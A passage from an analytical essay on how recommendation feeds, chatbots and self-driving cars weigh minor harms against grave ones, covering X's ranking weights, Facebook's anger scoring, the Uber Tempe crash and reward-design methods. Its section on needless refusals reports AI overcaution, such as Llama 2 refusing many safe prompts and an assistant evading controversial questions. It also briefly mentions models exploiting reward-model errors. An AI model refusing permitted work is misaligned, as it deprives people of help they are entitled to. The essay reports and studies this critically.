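| Mute | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Likes equal to one report | 738 | 468 | 331 |

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. A repost had a weight of 1 in 2023, so the post earns

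0.1 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.205 points.

A 0.056% chance of a report, about 1 in 1,800, is enough to cancel this. At that rate, if X shows the post to 10,000 such viewers and the predictions are accurate, they will produce 1,000 likes, 200 reposts, 100 replies and five or six reports, so each report offsets about 230 small positive signals.

After the August release, many people posted that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, calls this a myth. The formula uses the predicted chances that one viewer will like or report a post, and doesn't subtract 234 points each time somebody reports it. A like that is certain to happen adds only half a point, which about a 0.2% chance of a report would cancel. If the predictions are accurate, though, viewers for whom likes and reports exactly cancel will produce 468 likes for every report.

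The weights also reflect how often people perform each action, not only how bad X thinks it is. In a comment in the code, X's engineers explain that they adjusted for this because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total at all. An objective that only measured harm wouldn't need this correction, since a harm that hardly ever happens should contribute little. The correction may also help explain why a block, which seems more hostile, carries a smaller penalty than a tap on "not interested".

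### What X changed

X has often changed the relative weights it gives to user actions. In the week of the first release, Messing (2023) reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a reply was worth 27 reposts. Later tables give 13.5, and Narayanan mentions that the company had already updated the file once, so it may have halved the weight within days.

According to Mick, the penalty for "not interested" rose in four steps from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72. The weight of a like rose faster, so the number of likes needed to offset one likely "not interested" fell slightly, from 86 to 79. Over the same months, the weight of a click fell from 0.4 to 0.274, so the number of clicks needed almost doubled, from 108 to 203. Together, these changes strengthened protection against unwanted posts that attract clicks but slightly weakened it against those that attract likes.

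Two parts of the system limit the sum's effect. When a post's predicted harms outweigh its benefits, the software compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive total, however large the harm. Separate rules can also remove a post whatever its score, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X applies only to authors the viewer doesn't follow. Some of these checks catch harmless posts by mistake, which X tolerates more readily for strangers than for accounts the viewer follows.

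The more serious problem was that some harms earned positive points. People reply to posts that make them angry, and the formula counted an angry reply like any other. A team led by Ziv Epstein collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with the users' stated values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions but were how people engaged with posts they disagreed with.

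Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that X had known about the problem and fixed it the month before. X had given predicted replies on friends' posts "a 15x boost", which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the code, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, so a reply to a friend counts four times as much as a reply to a stranger, not 15 times. A stranger's post still gets the weight of 5 for a predicted angry reply, but it now competes with friends' posts that get 20. Bier published no data with his claim, and the study was observational, so neither shows how much of the ragebait came from this one weight.

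X has since acted against posts designed to attract replies. If its classifier labels a post as reply bait, the ranking is supposed to ignore the predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that X had switched this part on. This would help only when the classifier recognises the bait, and it might not label a sincere post that infuriates people.

Time spent looking at a post is similarly ambiguous. Narayanan was glad in 2023 that Twitter didn't seem to count it, because people stare at trashy content they would never share. By August 2026, each second of predicted viewing earned a post 0.004 points, so 125 seconds were worth as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Elon Musk announced a model that would predict viewing time better. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim may hold attention as well as a useful explanation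 does.

### Five points for anger

Facebook had encountered the problem of angry engagement earlier. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 describe a scoring formula the company introduced in 2018 to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. The emoji included an angry face, so before those adjustments, 200 angry reactions earned a post as many points as 1,000 likes.

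Giving angry reactions a positive weight is worse than leaving the harm out, because it raises the ranking of posts that make people angry. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The company lowered the weight of angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

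Giving anger a weight of zero still treats it as harmless, so Facebook had to rely on other signals to learn what people disliked. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes one such signal, a tool that lets people say in their own words what they want to see less of. The announcement doesn't give the weight of these complaints relative to likes or comments.

### Needless refusals

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user loses a few minutes or goes without an answer. The reward model from earlier, which took off 1 point for a needless refusal and 20 for a dangerous answer, shows how developers can score the two errors together. If an answer has a probability *p* of being dangerous, answering loses 20*p* points on average and refusing loses 1 − *p*. Answering is therefore better when

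20*p* < 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is below 1/21, about 4.8%. At a 5% risk, the best policy is to refuse everyone, including the 95 people in 100 whom an answer would have helped without doing any harm. If the penalty for a dangerous answer is 200 points, the limit falls to about 0.5%. If needless refusals carry no penalty, even the slightest risk is a reason to refuse.

Something close to this last case happened in early training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that an earlier Anthropic assistant often evaded controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasion as harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of overcaution with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is now several generations old,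 but the result shows how much harmless use a developer can lose when it penalizes only one kind of error.

OpenAI later scored its models' answers partly on explicit rules for how to refuse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added these scores to a reward model's score for helpfulness. They judged the trained models by F1, which is high only if a model both avoids unsafe answers and answers safe questions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score if they counted only the unsafe answers it avoided. Their method had an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

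OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy, whereas earlier models were trained to either answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a refusal rule has to guess what the user intends. For example, someone who asks how much energy is needed to ignite fireworks might be planning a display or an attack. A model following a refusal rule gives full details if it assumes good intentions and none if it assumes bad ones. GPT-5 is instead trained to give a response such as general guidance without the figures that an attacker would need. The training reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, which can include credit for pointing the user to a safe alternative.

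Yuan and her colleagues report that this made the model both safer and more helpful on questions with legitimate and dangerous uses, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. OpenAI was testing its own method, and GPT-5 also differed from the older model in other ways, though the team also ran a controlled comparison. A count of refusals also doesn't include partial answers, which leave a professional who needed the omitted figure about as badly off as a refusal would.

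Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that failing to help has real downsides in most cases, even if it is sometimes justified. It lists needless warnings, lectures and refusals over unlikely harms among the faults to avoid. It also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do so little.

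In effect, the amount of benefit needed to offset a harm varies with the harm's severity, but the document leaves the numbers to the model's judgement. It forbids a few acts whatever the benefit, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

Developers publish refusal rates in *system cards*, their reports on how they tested a model. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model refused 0.07% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.45% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. At 0.07%, a service that received a billion harmless requests a day would refuse 700,000 of them. But such rates depend on how close the test requests come to a forbidden subject. A low rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses, and comparing two companies' rates is of little use unless both used the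 same questions.

### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the car's software in its 2019 report on the collision.

The minor harm was abrupt braking for a hazard that wasn't there. Uber's engineers expected their unfinished software to raise false alarms, and sudden manoeuvres in response could be dangerous as well as unpleasant. So they added a delay called *action suppression*. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Engineers wrote this rule by hand. The car did not learn it from rewards, and nobody assigned false alarms a numerical penalty to weigh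 against a death.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the category changed, it discarded her earlier movements, which made her path hard to predict. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. By then it could no longer avoid a collision, and because the engineers had programmed it to brake at full strength only when that would prevent one, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

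At about 43 mph, a car covers 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, its speed after those 23 metres would have been about 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to respond. The delay removed most of the remaining chance to soften the impact. For one second, the rule gave a smooth ride lexical priority over safety, however likely the hazard was to be real.

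Uber's reasoning relied on the operator to act during that second. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. It also kept Volvo's braking system on and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. When Uber replayed the sensor data with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the time of the collision. That result also reflects the better tracking, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the delay alone.

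### Exchange rates between lives

The operators of these feeds and cars chose the rules the systems follow. A language model may also weigh some harms more heavily than others in ways that no one chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weightings by giving models pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. The outcomes included saving various numbers of people in different countries from a fatal illness.

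They asked each question several times and in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. On this model, the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the answers. To compare different numbers of lives, the team fitted a curve for each country,

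*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

in which *N* is the number of people saved. They found the exchange rate by setting the curves for two countries equal.

In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The researchers found that larger and more capable models tended to have more consistent preferences, which they took as evidence that the models have something like a value system. They proposed retraining models on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and tried this on a small model with some success.

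The ten-to-one figure is sensitive to errors in *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in their *b* values divided by *a*. A rate of ten corresponds to a difference of 2.3*a*, and an error of 0.7*a* in that difference would double or halve the rate. If the values of *a* differ, the rate changes with the number of lives. Because utility depends on the logarithm of the number of lives, going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 adds no more utility than going from one to two. The model's answers therefore resemble those of people who offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

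In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute that such answers reveal stable values. They found that models' stated preferences shifted with small changes in question format, often by more than the differences researchers wanted to measure. When they repeated the comparison of lives with a "no preference" option, GPT-4o mostly chose it. A forced choice turns a slight leaning into a ranking, which the curve then converts into a ratio.

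Their result doesn't make the original one meaningless. If software forces a model to choose between two options, such as which of two aid applications to rank higher, a slight leaning could affect thousands of decisions. But predicting those decisions would require testing the model in that setting, because the questions in *Utility Engineering* are hypothetical. A model that picks one country over another in an abstract comparison may still treat real applicants from the two countries the same.

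### What outsiders can't separate

None of these cases has a suitable control group. Nobody can rerun the Tempe crash with only the delay removed, and the NTSB's list of contributing factors shows that many other changes might have saved Herzberg. Feeds are easier to experiment on, but outsiders usually can't change individual weights. In an experiment published in Nature, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's ranked feed on for some users and off for others. This can show how the whole system affects people, but it can't separate the effects of the reward for replies, the penalty for reports, and the choice of which posts to rank.

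Partial disclosure adds to the difficulty. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 weights in an older version of the public code, all with a default value of zero because the company set the real values elsewhere. The August 2026 release includes real weights, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers can't learn to evade them. Amnesty International (2025) assessed the public code after the 2024 racist riots in the United Kingdom, during which false claims about an attacker spread on X. The feed's design may well have helped them spread, but the code alone can't show how far they would have spread under other weights.

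Researchers can change one weight at a time in a simulation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a model of X in which only the scoring rule varies. The model uses the 2023 weights for replies, reposts and likes. Twitter had published no weight for quoting a post, so the researchers set that one to 2.0. The users are also simulated, although how real people react to a changed feed is part of what anyone would want to know.

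## Alternatives to adding every harm with a fixed weight

Instead of using a weighted sum, a designer can cap a harm, rank it below others, ignore it below some level, or give each additional unit of it less weight. The designer can also have the system treat the weights as uncertain and ask people about them. Most of these methods rank policies in ways that no choice of fixed weights can reproduce.

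### What a summed reward can't express

Suppose a delivery van makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, each through either a northern or a southern village. The van's noise is a minor harm, and the company wants each village to bear it once a day, in either order. The reward the company gives the van for each trip depends only on the time of day and the route.

Let *m* stand for a morning reward and *e* for an evening reward. The two fair plans score *m*(north) + *e*(south) and *m*(south) + *e*(north). These scores add up to the same total as those of the two unfair plans, which send the van through the same village twice, so the fair plans can't both score higher than both unfair ones. If the company makes the fair plans tie for the best score, the unfair plans tie with them.

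This adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current situation, its action and what happens next, not on what it did earlier. If the agent's state is just its position, such a reward also can't capture the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

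The company could fix its problem by making the reward depend on the morning's route and penalizing a repeat. But a reward that depends on the whole past is generally hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so if a designer doesn't know which environment her system will operate in, there may be no correct reward for her to write.

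*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers an agent with several rewards, such as one for comfort and one for safety, and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns on each. It proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't reproduce rules that use caps or strict priorities, judge a policy by its worst return, or count how many targets it meets. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with objectives in place of people.

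If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a designer can find a reward that makes it the best policy. But Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among imperfect policies.

### Capping a harm

With a cap, the designer asks for the greatest benefit *B* among policies whose expected harm *H* is at most *h*. The standard way to solve such a problem is to write it as a Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge for exceeding the cap:

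*L* = *B* − λ(*H* − *h*).

The multiplier λ is zero or more. For a given λ, the term λ*h* is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises *L* also maximises *B* − λ*H*, a weighted sum in which λ is the weight of the harm. The designer doesn't choose λ. Training software can find it by raising λ while the harm is above the cap and lowering it while the harm is below the cap.

Suppose a taxi fleet can save its passengers at most 600√*h* hours a year by driving faster, if the company caps injuries at *h* a year. The slope of this curve, 300/√*h*, is λ, the number of extra hours passengers save for each extra injury the cap allows.

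| Cap on injuries per year | Hours saved | Implied exchange rate (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 hours per injury |
| 4 | 1,200 | 150 hours per injury |
| 25 | 3,000 | 60 hours per injury |

A company that sets the injury cap at 25 implicitly treats one injury as equal to 60 hours of its passengers' time. It is still weighing injuries against time, but it chooses a cap instead of a weight. The cap may be easier to choose because the company can compare it with the injury record of human drivers.

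A cap also works differently from a fixed weight as the system grows. If the fleet doubles, a fixed weight of 150 hours per injury would lead to eight injuries a year instead of four. A cap of four would still allow only four, and λ would rise to about 212 hours. If the company also caps jolts, a stricter limit on jolts can't push injuries above their own cap, but it makes journeys slower.

A weight of 150 gives the same best policy as a cap of four injuries. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate because the two rules still rank other policies differently. A policy that causes five injuries saves 1,342 hours and scores 1,342 − 150 × 5 = 592, while one that causes three saves 1,039 hours and scores 589. The weighted sum ranks the five-injury policy slightly higher, but the cap rules it out. If training never finds the four-injury policy, the two rules lead to cars that follow different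 policies.

Harm below a cap carries no penalty. If the company allows a million jolts a day and the fleet causes 900,000, λ is zero for jolts, so preventing some of them does not improve the objective, even if it would make nothing else worse. A cap on the expected number of injuries also permits rare disasters, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of 4,000 injuries adds only four to the expected number. The company would need a separate limit on the chance of a disaster. If no useful policy can meet the cap, the cars stay parked.

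### Ranking harms

Ranking gives grave harms strict priority, so that minor harms only break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as starting with every possible policy, keeping those that do best on the most important objective, then keeping those among them that do best on the second, and so on.

Suppose a taxi's first objective is to avoid deaths and its second is to avoid jolts. One route carries a risk of death of 1 in 100 million. Another would spare the passenger 50 jolts, but its risk is higher by 1 in a trillion. Because deaths rank first, the taxi takes the first route. If the fleet faced this choice a trillion times, it would save one life on average and cause 50 trillion extra jolts. But if parking is also an option, the taxis would never make a trip, however much the passenger needs it, because a parked taxi has no risk of killing anybody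 on the road.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore allows some slack at each level. A policy remains eligible if it comes within a set distance ε of the best one. If ε is a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip, taxis can drive, and comfort matters in choosing among the remaining policies. But the slack acts as a cap on added risk, and the software will use all of it whenever that makes the ride smoother. A fleet that makes 200,000 trips a day makes 73 million a year, so it could cause up to 73 more deaths a year than the safest policy. With ε at 1 in 100 million, it could cause up to 0.73 more.

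Slack also makes a choice depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose two routes have risks of 3 and 2 in 100 million, the riskier one is smoother, and ε is 1.5 in 100 million. Both routes are within ε of the lowest risk, so the taxi takes the smoother one. If a third route opens with a risk of 1 in 100 million and a very rough surface, the limit drops from 3.5 to 2.5 in 100 million. This eliminates the smoothest route, so the taxi switches to the route with a risk of 2 in 100 million. Partial aggregation has the same feature, because a claim's relevance depends on the strongest claim that competes with it.

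Learning such a policy is harder than learning one for a single reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a situation into the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) points out that this equation doesn't apply to ranked objectives. The few earlier methods that handled ranked objectives directly were rules of thumb without guarantees, and some never got the agent to its goal. The paper proposes fixes that help in many cases and a new algorithm that it claims only has the potential to solve the theoretical problem.

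Estimation errors also cause trouble. An agent that learns from experience can only estimate each policy's risk of death, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Without slack, random errors in these estimates would determine nearly every choice before the agent considered jolts.

### Ignoring harms below a threshold

A designer can instead keep the sum but leave out harms below a certain severity. The taxi company might penalize only sharp braking, for example. A car travelling at 12 metres per second that brakes at a steady *a* metres per second squared loses 6/*a* seconds compared with driving at full speed to its stopping point. Suppose the discomfort of each stop is as bad as 0.375*a*² seconds of delay, and that the car can't brake harder than 6 metres per second squared.

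| Braking rate | Delay | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 13.5 | 14.5 |

The best braking rate for passengers is 2. If the objective counts only delay, the car brakes at 6. If the company subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 5 points for any stop harder than 3, the best-scoring policy is to brake at exactly 3 every time.

This is a large improvement on no penalty, but the passenger suffers more than twice as much discomfort as at the best rate, and none of it is counted in the objective. Across a million stops a day, the uncounted discomfort is as bad as about 940 hours of delay. The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the time saved by harder braking. Braking at 6 instead of 3 saves a second, so a penalty of less than 1 point would not prevent it.

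Moving the threshold to 2 would give the right answer at this speed but not at others. By the same calculation, the best braking rate is about 2.5 at 24 metres per second and 1 at walking pace, so a single threshold of 2 would be too strict on a motorway and too lax in a car park. A penalty that rises smoothly with *a*² has no threshold for the software to brake up to, but the company would still have to set its weight correctly.

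Thresholds can also apply to a policy's total results. One rule that Skalse and Abate analyse ranks policies by how many targets they meet. Suppose a taxi company sets a target of 60 out of 100 for each of comfort, punctuality and fuel economy. A policy that scores 60 on all three then beats one that scores 100, 100 and 59. A policy that can't reach 60 for comfort ranks no lower if comfort falls to zero, because the rule treats missing a target by one point the same as missing it by sixty.

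### Making each extra point count for less

A sum lets a very good score in one respect make up for a terrible score in another. Suppose two chatbot answers score 9 and 1, and 5 and 4, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the scores favours the first answer by 10 to 9. Adding their logarithms favours the second:

ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20, but ln 5 + ln 4 = 3.00.

The logarithm is *concave*, meaning its curve flattens as the score rises, so training gains more from improving a bad score than from improving a good one.

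Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation of this kind from the way that developers usually train reward models. Such a model learns from pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. The researchers choose a reference answer for each request and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. If *r* is the answer's score and *r*₀ the reference's, the new score is

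*u* = ln σ(*r* − *r*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the answer is good. The new score is the logarithm of that probability. Adding the new scores for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore gives the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects, assuming that people's judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given request and answer.

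In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each of two respects, and another has a 45% chance in one and a 99% chance in the other. The original scores are the logarithms of the odds, so adding them amounts to multiplying the odds. The product is 9 × 9 = 81 for the first answer and (45/55) × 99 = 81 for the second, so their total scores are equal. Adding the transformed scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities instead, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second, so the first scores much higher.

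The transformation also reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the reward model. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably. With one common setting, training on the original scores would multiply the probability of the 99.9% answer relative to the 99% answer by about ten, while training on the transformed scores would multiply it by 1.01.

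Wang and his co-authors tested this on a small Google model, using human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. For harmlessness, the reference was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each request and set the reference score at the 85th percentile. A separate model judged the results. Training on the transformed scores improved the two qualities together more than training on the plain sum did, however far training moved the model from its starting point. Models trained on the plain sum usually did badly on one of the two qualities, and got worse when training moved them a long way.

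Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow the curve for their reward transformation from economics in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. Under the Inada conditions, an extra unit of a good such as bread is immensely valuable to someone who has none and worth almost nothing to someone with plenty. Their transformation has a threshold τ for an acceptable score. The transformed score loses β points for each point the original score falls below τ. Above τ, it follows a curve whose flattening depends on a third setting, γ.

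The best settings in their search were τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, which makes the upper part ln(*r* + 1). They applied the transformation only to harmlessness. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 1. Both answers have a plain sum of 1. After the transformation, the first scores 4 − 6 = −2 and the second scores 0 + ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

They trained a model with two billion parameters in this way and compared it with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred the transformed version in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. But more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Calculating from the 75% and the average preference that the researchers report, the transformed version won about a third of them and lost about a ninth.

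Removing the flattening above the threshold lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. Removing the double penalty below the threshold reduced helpfulness sharply because the model started to dodge questions. Since the plain sum gave the two qualities equal weight, the main comparison can't show whether the transformation works better than giving harmlessness a larger weight.

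The transformations stop helpfulness from making up for harm within one answer, but not across answers to different people, because training maximises the average score over many requests. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, an answer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being judged harmless loses 6.9 points, and a needless refusal with a 1-in-10 chance of being judged helpful loses 2.3, assuming each is fine in the other respect. Three such refusals therefore lower the total score as much as one almost certainly harmful answer.

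As with the Nash product, the ranking depends on where the scale starts. In Wang and colleagues' method, the reference answer sets the starting point, and a stricter reference for one quality makes that quality count for more.

Applying a curve to the total return is harder than applying one to a single answer. Skalse and Abate mention a choice between a certain 5 points and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5 to 5, but a cautious designer might prefer the 5 points. Taking the square root of the total would favour the 5 points, since √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the total return. The value of the next point would depend on how many the agent had already earned, so the agent would have to keep track of its score.

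### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods take the designer's numbers literally. With inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a robot treat them as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she tested her reward in some environment and that it led to roughly the behaviour she had in mind there. The robot then considers many possible sets of true weights and asks how well each explains the reward she wrote:

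P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × *V*).

Here *V* is the value, measured by the true weights, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment. β is higher when the robot assumes the designer is better at writing rewards. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities to calculate how probable each set of true weights is, given the written reward.

In the example of the robot that meets lava, the designer's test environment contained only dirt, grass and the target. The robot would have behaved the same way there whatever weight she gave lava, so the weight in her reward is no evidence of the true one. A taxi company would have the same problem if it developed its objective in a simulator where cars never crashed. Penalties of 1,000 and 10 million points for an injury would have produced identical driving, so the software should not rely on the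 1,000 in the company's file.

Representing uncertainty about a weight doesn't help if the robot plans with the average. Suppose the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors instead have the robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from its probability distribution. The robot then gives lava a weight of −10 and goes around it.

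They tested this on random maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no sensor that identified lava and had to work from raw measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known kinds of ground. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out which weights on the raw measurements could explain the designer's reward, and how uncertain those weights were.

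A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things that the designer forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point to compare rewards with. If the robot compares everything with its starting position, it tends to stay there whenever the weights are very uncertain. The researchers got better results by comparing with the robot's typical behaviour in the test environment, but they expect the right reference point to vary. The method also fails if the true reward isn't close to any of those the robot considers.

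### Asking people about what is missing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. By 2026, several teams had tried this with users. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that one environment may never force a choice between two harms. Its program samples different sets of weights that fit a person's answers so far and works out what a robot would do under each. It also searches possible changes to the environment, such as turning a grass path into gravel, for the one that would make the person's next choice most informative. The person then sees two routes and picks one.

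In the user study, 25 people answered six questions with each of three methods on two tasks. One task was to carry coffee over a table without passing above electronics, and the other was to deliver food while avoiding asphalt roads. The table shows the median correlation between the rewards the program learned and the true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Carrying coffee | Delivering food |
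|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two methods in the coffee task wasn't statistically significant. The researchers told participants which behaviour to prefer, so the study tested how well the program recovers known preferences rather than whether people can form sound ones.

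The correlation can also be high when the weight on a minor harm is wrong. Suppose a grave harm has a weight of 1 and a minor one a weight of 0.01, and the amounts of each vary equally and independently. If the program learns a weight of 0.02 for the minor harm, the correlation is still 0.99995, even though half as many minor harms would now outweigh the grave one.

People may also leave something out because they can't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such gaps in the demonstrations people give a robot. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug might always keep it upright but vary its distance from a laptop widely. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

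Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers measured how much the quality of the robot's learned behaviour changed, on a scale from the worst available result to the best.

| What people got before demonstrating again | Average change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the neglected feature | +0.021 |

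The gain was small, but extra demonstrations without an explanation made the robot slightly worse. The robot always named the right feature in this study, which it wouldn't always do in practice. The learning program also treated the explained demonstrations differently, on the assumption that people had attended to the named feature, so the difference isn't due to the wording alone.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same three researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask people to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it has learned about the features that people demonstrated carefully and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It discards its conclusions about the neglected features and asks mainly about them. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and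 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method of choosing questions. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

In a study with 12 people, the better starting point and an explanation of what to look for each improved the results significantly, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But in some simulations, explanations stopped helping after a few questions and then made the results worse. The simulated person had considered only the neglected feature, so her answers gave no information about how much it mattered compared with the others. One real participant was also unsure how much to prioritize the feature.

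This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants to weigh minor harms against grave ones. Asking about jolts alone can show that passengers dislike them, but learning how much jolts matter relative to something else requires a question that compares the two. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested this.

### Which mistakes each method prevents

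The taxi company could go wrong by ignoring jolts, by counting them in a way that lets them outweigh injuries or keeps every taxi parked, or by setting a threshold and having the cars brake as hard as it allows. None of the alternatives prevents all three mistakes.

| Method | Omitted harms | Minor harms that outweigh grave ones or favour inaction | Harms just within a limit |
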